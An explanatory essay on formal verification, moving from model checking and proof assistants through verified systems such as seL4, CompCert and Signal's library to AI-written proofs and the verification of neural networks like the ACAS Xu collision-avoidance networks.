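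Another method, *bounded model checking*, turns the search for a counterexample into a single formula. The formula is true for states v₀, v₁, …, v_k if v₀ is an initial state, each later state can follow the one before, and at least one of them breaks the rule. A solver then looks for values that make the formula true. For the draft program, it finds none with k = 2, but with k = 3 it finds the run from Monday to Wednesday. Clarke reports a circuit with 9,510 latches, each storing one bit, for which the formula had about 4 million variables. The solver found the shortest fault, 37 steps long, in 69 seconds.

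If the solver finds no counterexample for some k, a longer one may still exist. In the ten-state model, every state is reachable within three steps, so if the repaired program passes with k = 3, it has no counterexample of any length. For a large circuit, working out how many steps are enough can be too hard, and engineers may know only that there is no fault within, say, 50 steps.

SMT solvers can also prove a rule for runs of any length by combining the search with an invariant. They handle whole numbers directly, so the model can keep the real dates t and n and the full 14 days, even though it then has infinitely many states. The repaired program suspends a payment only when n + 14 ≤ t, so the rule holds when the suspension begins. To show that it stays true on later days, the solver looks for numbers with n + 14 ≤ t but not n + 14 ≤ t + 1, and finds none. This argument assumes that n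 stays the same during the suspension. If a reminder letter in May overwrote the date of a notice from March, the solver would find a breach.

A third approach is to leave details out of the model. Suppose a model of the draft program records s and whether the payment is suspended, but omits q. The states (–, –), (0, –) and (1, –) then merge into a single state, "no letter sent, payment running". Because a suspension can follow (1, –), it can also follow the merged state, so the checker reports that the program may suspend a payment on the first day, before anybody has queued a letter. The real draft cannot do this. Such a *spurious* counterexample shows that the model omits too much, so the tool restores q and searches again. This time it finds the real fault. *Model Checking* describes this loop of abstraction and refinement, which Microsoft's SLAM project used for software.

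The repaired program can still be checked without q. Leaving q out reduces its ten states to four (letter not sent, and letter sent today, yesterday or earlier), and the notice rule holds in all of them. The rule therefore also holds in the full model, because every run of the full model has a counterpart in the smaller one. The same reasoning works for any property that has to hold on every run, but not for a claim that a certain kind of run exists, since the smaller model may contain runs that the full one does not.

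### Proofs that a small program checks

A model checker or SMT solver is a complicated program, and a mistake in it could lead it to report that a faulty system meets its specification. Proof assistants such as Lean, Rocq (formerly called Coq) and Isabelle reduce this risk by separating the search for a proof from the checking. Each has a small component called the *kernel*, which contains the rules of a logic. One such rule is that B follows from A and "if A, then B". The kernel accepts a theorem only if every step in the proof follows one of its rules, whether a mathematician, an automatic search or a language model wrote the proof.

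The central step in the repayment proof looks like this in Lean:

```
theorem step (d p r : Nat) (h : r ≤ d) :
    (d - r) + (p + r) = d + p := by omega
```

Nat is the type of whole numbers from 0 upwards, and h names the assumption that the deduction is no larger than the debt. The word omega calls an automatic procedure for arithmetic, which finds a proof and passes it to the kernel. If a bug in omega produced a wrong proof, the kernel would reject it.

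The theorem needs h because subtraction on Nat in Lean stops at 0, so 50 − 100 is 0. This means the two r's do not always cancel as they do in school algebra. With d = 50, p = 200 and r = 100, the left side is 300 and the right side is 250, so the theorem is false without h. To understand a machine-checked theorem, a reader has to know what its symbols mean in that system.

Isabelle protects its theorems in another way, taken from Robin Milner's LCF system of the 1970s. It represents theorems as a type of data that only the kernel can create. Other parts of Isabelle can combine existing theorems in complex ways, but they must use the kernel to make a new one.

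Light Blue Touchpaper's *Formal CHERI* describes a large proof in Isabelle about the design of Morello, a prototype processor from the chip designer Arm. On most processors, a program can try to read memory at any address. Morello also offers *capabilities*, which are addresses that carry the limits of the memory they give access to. A program may narrow these limits but never widen them. The researchers proved that, during normal execution, no code can increase the capabilities available to it, even if an attacker wrote the code.

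### From specification to machine code

The ten-state model of the notice rule is far simpler than a program that runs in an office. That program is source code that works with a database, and a compiler translates it into instructions for a processor. A proof about the model carries over to the program only if the program behaves like the model. One way to show this is to prove *refinement*, which means that the detailed system can do only what the abstract one allows.

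Whoever writes the proof defines a mapping from each state of the source code to the matching state of the abstract specification. They then show that the source code starts in a state that matches an initial state of the specification, and that each of its steps matches either a step of the specification or no change. Steps that match no change must be allowed because source code takes many small steps. To suspend a payment, it reads the date of the notice, adds 14, compares the result with today's date and writes "suspended" into the file. Only the last of these changes anything that is part of the specification's state. If both conditions hold, every run of the source code matches a run of the specification, so the notice rule also holds for the source code.

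Refinement proofs often turn up mistakes in how data is represented. In the specification, n is infinite when the office has given no notice. A programmer might store n as a 32-bit number and let the largest one, 4,294,967,295, stand for infinity. When the program adds 14, the sum on many machines wraps round past 0 to 13. Today's date, counted in days from some distant starting point, is later than day 13, so the program suspends the payments of people who never got a letter. The refinement proof fails at this step because the specification doesn't allow a suspension when n is infinite. The programmer can fix the mistake by testing for the special value before adding 14.

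The same kind of proof can link source code to machine code. Researchers can prove once that a compiler translates every program correctly, as Leroy and his colleagues did for the CompCert compiler, or prove that a single translation is correct, as researchers did for the operating-system kernel seL4. If the machine code refines the source code, and the source code refines the specification, then the machine code refines the specification. Secrecy needs a separate argument because refinement can remove possible runs, which can break secrecy.

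### What remains in the trusted base

The office's program can suspend payments without notice if something in the trusted base is wrong, even if a kernel has checked every step of a complete proof that the machine code satisfies the notice rule.

That base includes the kernel, the compiler that builds it and the computer that runs it. Developers of proof assistants have found and fixed kernel bugs, but a small kernel is easier to inspect than a whole proof assistant, and a different checker can recheck the proof. In practice, the theorem's statement and assumptions matter more. Proof assistants let users add axioms without proving them, and someone who adds a false one can prove anything. A careful reader therefore reads the theorem and the axioms it depends on, and can rely on the kernel to check the proof.

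A proof about source code alone depends on a mathematical definition of what each instruction in the programming language does. If this definition is wrong, the proof may be about a language that no compiler implements. But once a second proof connects the source code to machine code using the same definition, the source language no longer appears in the final theorem. An error in the definition might have made one of the two proofs impossible, but it cannot make the combined theorem false. Chaining the proofs therefore removes the language definition from the trusted base, although it makes the proofs longer.

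The description of the hardware has to be assumed correct, because there is no lower-level mathematical description to prove it against. The Morello researchers used tests to gain confidence in theirs. Arm had defined the processor in its own language, ASL, and the researchers worked from a translation into another language, Sail. A tool can turn the Sail version into both definitions for the proof assistant and a working simulator. The researchers also used the Sail version to automatically generate tests that covered most of it, and compared the results with other implementations. Light Blue Touchpaper reports several bugs in Arm's original definition, in implementations and in the researchers' own tools, none of which affected the security properties. Neither the proof nor the definition covers a manufacturing fault in an individual chip.

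The proof also depends on assumptions about the office. If the post room marks letters as sent when it puts them in a tray by the door, but the van collects them only on Fridays, then s starts too early and the proof still succeeds.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

Every proof so far has been about a particular program, and somebody had to find the invariant or build the model. Rice (1953), in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, proved that even a tool built to check a single nontrivial property cannot give the right answer for every program.

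The exact statement of Rice's theorem relies on numbering all programs 0, 1, 2 and so on. Each program's outputs form a set of whole numbers, which may be empty. The sets that programs can produce are called *recursively enumerable*. For any collection A of such sets, the *index set* of A consists of the numbers of all programs whose output sets belong to A. An index set is *recursive* if some procedure always finishes and correctly decides whether any given number is in the set. Sakharov states in *Rice's Theorem* that if the index set of A is recursive, A is either empty or contains all recursively enumerable sets.

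If a property depends only on what programs output, and some programs have it while others lack it, then no procedure can decide for every program whether it has the property. The usual proof relies on Turing's 1936 result that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it finishes. Suppose a procedure could decide the property "never outputs a number above 100", which the office might want for its deductions. For any program X, one could write a new program that runs X and then, if X finishes, outputs 101. The new program has the property exactly when X never finishes, so the procedure would also decide whether X finishes, which is impossible. The argument works for any other property of this kind, after replacing "outputs 101" with something that changes the answer for that property.

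Rice's theorem does not cover properties of a program's text or running time. For example, one can decide whether a program finishes within 1,000 steps by running it for 1,000 steps. It is also still possible to prove things about a particular program, such as the repayment loop. Rice remarked, "Of course there will exist special methods for particular functions." But for any property the theorem covers, a sound proof system will leave some programs undecided. If the system could prove or refute the property for every program, one could decide the property by searching through all possible proofs until a proof or refutation appeared, and the theorem rules out any such procedure.

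Rice showed that the problem remains even if we use only programs that always finish. For example, a program can take a number k, run X for k steps, and output 101 if X has finished by then and 0 if it hasn't. This program finishes for every k, but whether it ever outputs 101 depends on whether X ever finishes.

If a program has a finite number of states, a model checker can in principle search all of them. Every real computer has finite memory, so strictly speaking Rice's theorem doesn't apply to it. But a computer with one gigabyte of memory has about 2^8,000,000,000 possible states, a number with 2.4 billion digits. Exhaustive search is practical only when people design a system, or a model of it, with few enough states or enough regularity.

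Another solution is to require programmers to supply a proof with each program. A kernel can always check a proof, even though no procedure can always find one. The office would then reject some correct programs because nobody had proved them correct, and programmers would learn to write loops whose invariants are easy to state.

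## What have proofs established about working software, and what did they miss?

A few large proofs cover real programs that have been in use long enough for other people to attack them, test them with random inputs and read the parts the proofs left out.

### The seL4 kernel

An operating system's kernel controls memory and the processor and keeps other programs apart, so a fault in it can expose everything else on the machine. In *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel*, Klein and colleagues (2009) proved in Isabelle that the C code of one small kernel refines an abstract specification of what each call to it should do. Under the proof's assumptions, the kernel never crashes, never writes past the end of a buffer and always returns from a call.

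The kernel had about 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly. The proof had about 200,000 lines, or 23 for each line of C. Designing and writing the kernel took about 2.2 person-years. The proof took about 20 person-years, including 9 spent on tools and libraries that later projects could reuse.

Comparing the C code with the specification turned up 160 bugs. Testing, early use and static analysis had found only 16 of them. Most were typing errors, misreadings of the specification or places a programmer had forgotten to update. Many could still have crashed the kernel or let an attacker in.

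Expert hackers later attacked the kernel. Brookings' *Formal methods as a path toward better cybersecurity* describes how DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, loaded special software into a helicopter's flight computer and invited hackers to break in, which they failed to do. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* (Klein et al., 2018) explains that seL4 ran on that helicopter, and that attackers who already controlled one compartment of the computer could not get out of it. Such tests are limited by the attackers' time and imagination, but this one exercised the physical machine.

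The 2009 proof assumed that the compiler, assembly code, start-up code and hardware were correct. Sewell, Myreen and Klein (2013) removed the assumption about the compiler by proving that the kernel's machine code matches its C code.

### CompCert under random testing

Leroy and his colleagues proved the C compiler CompCert correct in Coq. In 2009 Leroy reported that the development ran to 42,000 lines and took about three person-years. Yang, Chen, Eide and Regehr tested CompCert alongside mainstream compilers in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011).

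Csmith is a tool that generates random C programs, each with only one correct result. Its creators compiled each program with several compilers, ran the compiled versions, and compared the results. Any difference meant that at least one compiler had made a mistake. In three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs to compiler developers, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, the two most widely used open-source compilers. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid program and silently produced wrong code for another.

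CompCert had bugs too, but in different places. Some were in its front end, the part that reads the source text, which nobody had verified at the time. Another came from its description of the PowerPC processor, which left out a limit on one instruction. The instruction has room for a 16-bit number, so it can't hold anything below −32,768. For a program that needed a lot of stack memory, CompCert produced the instruction with −44,432. The proof was correct for the processor as described. The next tool in the chain rejected the instruction, so the user got an error message instead of a faulty program.

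In the part of the CompCert compiler that the proof covered, the testing tool Csmith found none of the optimisation bugs it had found in all the other compilers tested. By early 2011, CompCert's development version was the only one of these compilers in which Csmith could find no wrong-code errors, after about six years of processor time. This is probably the best evidence that a proof makes a difference in practice, because the researchers used the same tool on verified and unverified compilers and had no stake in CompCert.

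### Sixteen bugs in three distributed systems

Fonseca, Zhang, Wang and Krishnamurthy went looking for bugs in three verified systems in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017). The systems were IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, in which several computers exchange messages so as to act as one reliable service. By reading code and running tests, the researchers found 16 bugs:

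| Where the bug lay | Bugs |
|---|---|
| The shim, unverified code that connects the verified part to files and the network | 11 |
| The specification | 3 |
| The verification tools | 2 |

Chapar's proof assumed that the network never delivers the same message twice, but its shim used UDP, a network protocol that can deliver duplicates. A duplicate could leave the stored data inconsistent. In Verdi, a crash while the shim was saving a snapshot could lose data. One bug in the verification tools could make them accept a program they had not verified.

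The researchers found no bugs in the protocols, the rules by which the computers reach agreement. The proofs covered these protocols, which are notoriously hard to get right. The team then built a testing toolkit that focuses on the border between verified and unverified code, and it automatically detected 13 of the 16 bugs. All three systems were research prototypes, so the study is better evidence of where bugs tend to occur than of how many a well-maintained product would contain.

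### What happened to the cost

The seL4 proof took 20 person-years for 8,700 lines of code, more labour than almost anyone could spare. Language models have quickly changed this. *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, from the verification company Galois, reported that Anthropic's programming agent could complete many complex proof steps alone but needed an expert as its "project manager".

By mid-2026, people were doing a smaller share of the proof work. Lean FRO (2026), the non-profit that develops Lean, describes how Ilya Sergey of the National University of Singapore verified the borrow checker of Move, a language for blockchain contracts. A borrow checker rejects programs that might use the same piece of data in conflicting ways. The verification took 39,000 lines of Lean and 27 working days, compared with an estimated five to six months without AI. Claude did the routine cases and repaired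 broken proofs, but Sergey had to find the new ideas, and the reasoning about function calls alone took him two days. The start-up Theorem claims a larger gain on an easier job, translating all 1,276 statements of a textbook from Rocq to Lean. It reports that this took about two person-days of human effort instead of an estimated 2.75 person-years.

In both cases only the smaller number was measured. Nobody did the work by hand for comparison, and people who have just finished a task quickly may misjudge how long it would otherwise have taken. Even if Theorem's estimate is too high by a factor of two or three, the gain would still be more than a hundredfold.

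### No-crash proofs for 123 libraries

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) announces proofs by the company's security researchers and Theorem about the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries written by other people. All of the libraries come from OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for *fuzzing* (running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs and watching for crashes).

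A fuzz test needs an entry point, a short program that takes any string of bytes and hands it to the library, for instance to an image decoder as though it were a picture. The entry point may also contain assertions, such as "unpacking a packed file gives back the original". A fuzzer tries some of the possible inputs. The researchers kept the entry point and replaced "the inputs we tried" with "all inputs":

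for every input x under 64 MB, program(x) exits normally

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) defines exiting normally here as exiting without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion. Claude wrote the proofs for 239 entry points, and Rocq's kernel checked them. The work took a few weeks. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) reports that it produced 180 million lines, about 750,000 for each entry point.

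Fuzz tests make convenient specifications because the libraries' own developers had already written them, so nobody had to work out what each library is meant to do. But many of these tests check very little. For example, an image decoder that returned a blank picture for every file would pass a test that only checks for crashes.

Failed proofs revealed hundreds of bugs, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*. In one library, a counter could drop below zero while data was being unpacked and cause an out-of-bounds write. An image decoder failed only on an input of about 64 MB on a machine with more than 2 GB of memory, a combination few fuzzers would try. RBC-Ukraine also lists an out-of-bounds read that depended on the order of file operations, a logical error that let users bypass a restriction on loading files, and a flaw in libexpat, a popular XML parser.

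The theorems cover single-threaded programs that contain all the library code they need and have a fixed amount of memory, running on a model of a RISC-V processor with Linux. Most servers use a different instruction set, so the compiler produces different machine code for them, which the proofs do not cover. Fixing a bug in the shared source code helps users on every processor, so most users may benefit more from the bug fixes than from the theorems. Claude also patched some of the libraries before proving them correct, so those proofs apply only to the patched versions, and users benefit once the maintainers adopt the patches.

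### Signal's compiled library

In *AlphaProof Code: Verifying Signal's Security at the Machine-Code Level* (2026), Google DeepMind used a much richer specification for a single target, libsignal, the library that encrypts messages in the Signal app. The paper covers the version that runs under Linux on 64-bit Arm processors, the kind in most phones.

The proofs cover two parts of the protocol. PQXDH lets two people agree on a first secret key even if one of them is offline, and is meant to keep that key safe from future quantum computers. The Triple Ratchet keeps changing the keys during the conversation, so that someone who steals one can read as few earlier and later messages as possible. Libnanews' *Signal* lists the properties as confidentiality, authentication and certain protections after a key has leaked.

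People and language models turned these goals into formal statements, and human experts reviewed every one. Agents running on DeepMind's Gemini models then wrote the proofs. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* reports about 1.2 million lines of Lean for reasoning about the protocol and 5.3 million for connecting it to individual machine instructions. All of this depends on about 26,000 lines, containing the specification and the description of the machine, that a reader has to inspect or trust. The proof takes the security of the basic cryptographic components as an assumption, so the theorem shows, roughly, that if the ciphers are as strong as cryptographers believe, this code uses them in a way that protects the messages.

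The team also put two long-fixed bugs back into a copy of the library. ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026) reports that in both cases the system produced a machine-checked proof that the faulty version was insecure. These proofs are a good check on the specification. A failed attempt to prove the faulty versions secure would have been much weaker evidence, since proof attempts also fail for correct programs.

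DeepMind found no new flaws in the code. It says the verification took four weeks, but UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol* reports that the Signal Foundation's earlier proofs sped up the work. DeepMind has not disclosed the cost. The researchers told Tom's Hardware that "once proofs become cheap, the hard question is what to prove", and that most of their effort went into specifications.

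They also call this the first time anyone has formally verified the implementation of a widely deployed protocol of this kind. The claim depends heavily on "widely deployed", because Protzenko and colleagues verified an implementation of Signal in 2019, though one they had written themselves for the purpose. WhatsApp uses the same protocol, but the theorem is about one binary file and carries over to another app only if that app runs the same code under the same conditions. Some journalists wrote in headlines that DeepMind had proved WhatsApp's encryption too. Even within Signal, the proof does not rule out code elsewhere in the app that copies messages before encrypting them.

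### Benchmark scores

Both projects chose their own targets, so neither gives a success rate, which benchmarks are meant to provide. Verina, a set of small programming tasks in Lean, tests whether a model can write code, a specification and a proof that they match. When Ye and colleagues introduced it in 2025, the best general-purpose model proved fewer than 5% of the theorems on a single try. Logical Intelligence now reports scores on Verina of 100% for its own Aleph Prover and 96.8% for Aristotle, a competing prover from Harmonic. On 100 tasks from real software, it reports 94% for Aleph Prover, 69% for Aristotle and 65% for Gemini 3 Pro.

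The rise from 5% to 100% somewhat overstates the progress, because the early figure allowed only one attempt, while an agent can read the error message and try again. A vendor also reported the scores itself, and its comparison uses an older Gemini than the one used for the Signal proofs. More importantly, tasks in benchmarks like Verina are single functions with a specification already written, so they don't test the part of the work that took DeepMind longest.

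*AI coding benchmarks need proofs not just tests* examines bugs from SWE-bench, a benchmark that grades models' repairs to real projects by running the projects' own tests. In the cases it describes, the tests could not distinguish the faulty code from the later correction, but a formal specification could. The paper also describes programs that pass their tests but that no prover could show to be correct or incorrect within the available budget.

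### What an outsider can recheck

To recheck one of these proofs, an outsider needs the proof files, a checker, and the exact binary or source code that the theorem mentions, but doesn't need access to the language model.

| Work | Running the checker can confirm | The developer's word for |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and Theorem | that a program exits normally on every permitted input in the RISC-V and Linux model, where the proof is public | the few weeks of work and any proofs that remain private |
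| AlphaProof Code | that the security theorems follow from the 26,000 trusted lines | the four weeks, the amount of human help and the cost |
| Aleph Prover | any individual proof that the company publishes | the scores, unless all the proofs are public |

Anthropic has published only a selection, including the proofs for programs that needed no changes and the specifications of programs that Claude could not prove. The specifications are useful because they let outsiders see some of the failures too.

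*AXLE (2026)*, which describes an online service for checking Lean proofs, lists several ways a file can compile without errors and still not prove what it was supposed to prove. For example, whoever writes the file can add an axiom or prove a weaker theorem without saying so. The service therefore compares the file with a separate statement of the theorem and permits only three standard axioms. This check assumes that every fact in the file passed through Lean's kernel in the normal way, but someone determined to cheat can use Lean's programming features to add one that didn't. Stricter tools such as lean4checker and Comparator exist for such cases.

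The checker can also be wrong. In *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), the security firm Trail of Bits reports finding a bug in Lean that made a bogus few-line proof of the theorem appear checked. The bug affected every stable version up to 4.33.1, and Lean's developers have since fixed it. The usual precaution, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, is to run a proof through several kernels written by different people in different programming languages, because they are unlikely to share a bug.

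Somebody has to read the theorem to judge whether it supports the announcement, because none of these checks shows that. The Ethereum Foundation did this in a review of SP1, a system that produces cryptographic evidence that a program ran correctly. The developer had proved that any run which passes SP1's internal checks follows the rules of the processor. The reviewers pointed out that the developer had not proved the converse, so SP1 might still reject a correct run.

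Red Sky Alliance's *When Computer-Proven Security Leaves Room for Doubt* summarises a review by the cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi, who found missing validation checks and the possible reuse of numbers that must be used only once in cryptographic libraries with a reputation for being verified. He also found the same kinds of gaps in Amazon's verified cryptography, but Amazon states which portions its proofs cover and reruns the checker after every code change.

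### "Nobody reads these proofs"

Two much-quoted objections to program verification are older than any of this software. *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), by De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, makes one of them. It argues that mathematicians believe a theorem only after colleagues have read the proof, explained it to students, simplified it and used the result elsewhere without running into trouble. Many published proofs turn out to be wrong, and this process is how mathematicians find out. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis wrote that "nobody is going to run into a friend's office with a program verification," because proofs about programs are too long, shallow and dull ever to go through this process.

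The three authors imagined a programmer who feeds a 300-line program into an automatic verifier and comes back hours later to a 20,000-line proof and the word VERIFIED. They thought he would have little reason to believe it. Their imagined ratio of about 67 lines of proof per line of program turned out to be close to that of *SafeJIT (2026)*, a verified engine that translates programs into machine code while they run. SafeJIT has 485,000 lines of Lean for 6,500 lines of C, or about 75 to 1. The Lean code covers two types of processor, with 221,000 lines for one and 264,000 for the other. The ratio was 45 to 1 in the first version and rose as the developers made the engine faster.

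De Millo and his colleagues were also right that nobody reads such proofs. But their conclusion follows only if reading is the best way to find a mistake in a proof, and for a long, dull one it clearly isn't. A proof checker's kernel applies the same rules to the ten-millionth step as to the first. People still have to read the theorem, the assumptions and the kernel. In AlphaProof Code, these trusted lines are only about one in 250, but that is still 26,000 lines, three times as long as the C code of seL4, and they are almost as dull to read as the proofs themselves.

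The objection has more force when people want to understand why something is true. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, in 17 million lines of Lean produced with Claude. The mathematician Alex Kontorovich said in the Associated Press' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026) that there was a very good chance the proof would satisfy him, because the computer checks more strictly than he does, but that he did not understand it yet. That leaves most of a mathematician's work undone, whereas someone who sends a message through Signal mainly needs the theorem about its software to be true.

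De Millo and his colleagues also argued that real programs change constantly and that every change invalidates the proof. This was a serious practical problem for decades. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean (2026)* still describes proof updates as frequent and tedious, but its agents now do much of the repair when the code or the tools change, and Lean checks the result.

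### "A proof concerns a model"

In *Program Verification: The Very Idea*, Fetzer (1988) accepted that proofs can be certain about an abstract machine, but argued that this certainty does not extend to a physical chip, because only observation can support the claim that the chip obeys the same axioms. He concluded that verification as a completely reliable way to guarantee how a program performs was "not even a theoretical possibility".

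Ten computer scientists wrote to the journal to protest that Fetzer's article should never have appeared, and several correspondents objected that no competent researcher believed what he was attacking. Hoare had indeed named the reliability of the electronics as a limit in 1969. But buyers did not always hear about such limits. In the 1980s Britain's Ministry of Defence promoted Viper, a microprocessor for safety-critical systems, as formally proved. Cohn, who had worked on the proof, warned in *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification* (1989) that it concerned descriptions of the chip and could not extend to the chip itself. Charter Technologies, which had bought rights to Viper, sued the ministry in 1991, alleging that it had misrepresented what the proof showed, but went out of business before a court could decide the case.

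Fetzer's logical point is sound, and several later failures fit it. CompCert's description of the PowerPC omitted a limit that one of the processor's instructions has. In January 2018 researchers published Meltdown and Spectre, attacks that recover secrets from the traces a processor leaves when it runs instructions ahead of time and then discards the results. seL4's hardware model did not include this behaviour, so the proofs did not cover these attacks, and the developers had to add a separate defence against Meltdown on Intel processors.

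The same thing can happen in a layer of software below the verified one. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, the blogger kirancodes describes fuzzing a verified version of the compression library zlib and finding a buffer overflow in the Lean runtime, the unverified code that Lean programs run on. Regehr (2026), one of the researchers behind Csmith, said that it reminded him of fuzzing CompCert fifteen years earlier. Some developers now say what their proofs leave out. *FloatLib (2026)*, a verified library for arithmetic with fractions, states that its proofs concern Lean functions and do not verify the machine instructions that execute them.

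The best reply to Fetzer is that his argument applies to all engineering. Nobody can deduce from mathematics alone that a bridge will stand, yet engineers calculate the loads, because a bridge that fails in the calculation will probably also fail when built. Proof is useful in practice if the model of the machine is wrong less often than the program, and the record suggests that it is. Millions of people run programs on the same processor and between them would notice most errors in its basic instructions, whereas a new program has not been tested this way. Random testing found hundreds of bugs in ordinary compilers but very few caused by a wrong description of a processor.

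Meltdown and Spectre show the limits of that reply. Millions of people had used the affected processors for years without noticing anything wrong, because the processors returned correct results. They leaked information through timing, which hardly anyone had been examining.

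## Can a system that learned its behaviour from data be verified?

People wrote the programs in the examples so far, and whoever wrote a line could usually say what it was for. Suppose the benefits office now wants to catch forged payslips. Nobody can write down rules for spotting a forgery, so clerks mark the forged ones among 50,000 old payslips, and the office trains a *neural network* on them. A neural network is a long calculation with many adjustable numbers, called *weights* or *parameters*. Training gradually changes the weights until the network's answers mostly agree with the clerks' marks. The weights then determine the network's behaviour, but nobody can say what any one of them is for.

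In one respect the network is easier to verify than an ordinary program. It typically performs additions, multiplications and a few simple functions in a fixed order, so it always finishes, and Rice's theorem doesn't rule out verifying it. For example, a verifier can try to prove that no image in a precisely defined set scores above 0.9. But the office wants to know that the score is high exactly when the payslip is a forgery, and nobody has a formula for "forgery", which the office could have used instead of the network.

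### A network with two units

Many networks use a function called *ReLU* (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into 0. Here is a very small network whose inputs a and b lie between 0 and 1:

y = ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a)

The task is to prove that y is never more than 1.5.

The simplest method follows the range of each number through the calculation. Since a and b lie between 0 and 1, a − b and b − a both lie between −1 and 1. Each ReLU therefore outputs a number between 0 and 1, and their sum is at most 2. This bound is correct but doesn't prove the claim, because the method treats the two ReLUs as if they could both reach 1 at once, even though a − b and b − a can't both be 1.

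Splitting the problem into two cases fixes this. If a ≥ b, then b − a is not positive, so the second ReLU gives 0 and y = a − b, which is at most 1. If a < b, the first ReLU gives 0 and y = b − a, which is also at most 1. So y never exceeds 1, and the claim holds.

There is also a way to prove it without splitting. For x between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) never rises above the straight line (x + 1)/2, which meets it at both ends. Replacing both ReLUs with this line gives

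y ≤ (a − b + 1)/2 + (b − a + 1)/2 = 1

The a's and b's cancel because the lines, unlike the ranges, keep track of where each number came from.

If the claim had been y ≤ 0.9, no method could have proved it, and a search would eventually have found a counterexample such as a = 1, b = 0.

### Why large networks are hard

Verifiers do the same on a larger scale. *Bound propagation* carries ranges or straight-line bounds through the network layer by layer. If the final bound is too loose, *branch and bound* splits the problem in two, for instance by the sign of one ReLU's input, and computes new bounds for each half. It keeps splitting any part that remains unproved. A network with 300 ReLUs has up to 2^300 combinations of signs, or about 2 × 10^90. The verifier usually doesn't have to check most of them, because one split can determine the signs for many other ReLUs, as it did for both in the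 example.

In *On the Verification of ML Systems and Models*, Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues distinguish complete methods, which give a definite answer if they have enough time, from incomplete ones. Neither kind ever passes a faulty network, but an incomplete method may fail to prove a true property, as the ranges did above. Incomplete methods are usually faster, so many tools try one before they start splitting.

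There is good reason to think that no method will be fast on every network. Some logical puzzles have conditions such as "p or q or not r", where each letter must be true (1) or false (0). One can turn such a puzzle into a network whose inputs are the letters, each allowed to vary between 0 and 1. For this condition the network computes ReLU(r − p − q), which is 1 if the condition fails and 0 if it holds. For each letter x it also computes x − ReLU(2x − 1), which is 0 only if x is exactly 0 or 1. None of these terms is ever negative, so their sum is 0 only at a solution of the puzzle. Proving that the sum is always positive means proving that the puzzle has no solution.

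A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore also be fast on every such puzzle. No known method is, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. In technical terms, verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is *NP-complete*, as *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) showed. This is a worst-case result, and the paper's own experiments went considerably better.

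### The ACAS Xu networks

ACAS Xu is a system that helps unmanned aircraft avoid collisions. Its developers had stored the best advice for each situation in a table of over 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about memory on certified flight hardware. As a possible replacement, researchers trained 45 networks that together take up less than 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLUs and takes five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. It scores five possible advisories: "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to either side. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

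Earlier purpose-built verification tools had handled networks with perhaps 10 to 20 hidden units. Katz and colleagues used a method that temporarily allows wrong values for some ReLUs, repairs them one by one, and splits the problem into cases on a ReLU only after repairing it five times. Splitting on about a tenth of the ReLUs often settled all the others. For 42 of the networks, they proved that the advice is never "clear of conflict" in two kinds of encounter with an aircraft directly ahead. They also tried to prove a limit on the "clear of conflict" score when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. They succeeded for 41 networks, using more than four days of computing in total, and ran out of time on the other four.

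They also expected that no network would score "clear of conflict" as the *worst* option when the other aircraft was distant and slower, but they found counterexamples in 35 networks. They later decided that this behaviour was acceptable, because the networks strongly tend to repeat their previous advice. The counterexamples therefore led them to correct the specification rather than the networks.

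These properties could be written because the inputs are physical quantities, and "directly ahead" is a range of angles. The proofs cover only the advice at one instant, given correct sensor readings, so they don't show that the aircraft won't collide. A proof about a whole flight would also require a model of how both aircraft move.

### The 2026 competition

Since 2020, researchers have compared their neural network verifiers in a yearly competition. Each task consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and a wrong answer loses fifteen times as many points as a right one gains. The main part of the 2025 contest had eight teams and 16 sets of tasks (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025). The 2026 contest had 13 tools and 24 sets with 3,373 tasks (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, *The 7th International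 Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, 2026).

The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines straight-line bounds with branch and bound and runs on graphics processors. It settled 3,164 tasks, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 3,108. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent.

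The winner's results on five of the sets show how much the difficulty varies:

| Networks | Parameters | Tasks | Proved | Counterexample | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| VGG-16, an image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
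| Traffic-sign readers | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |

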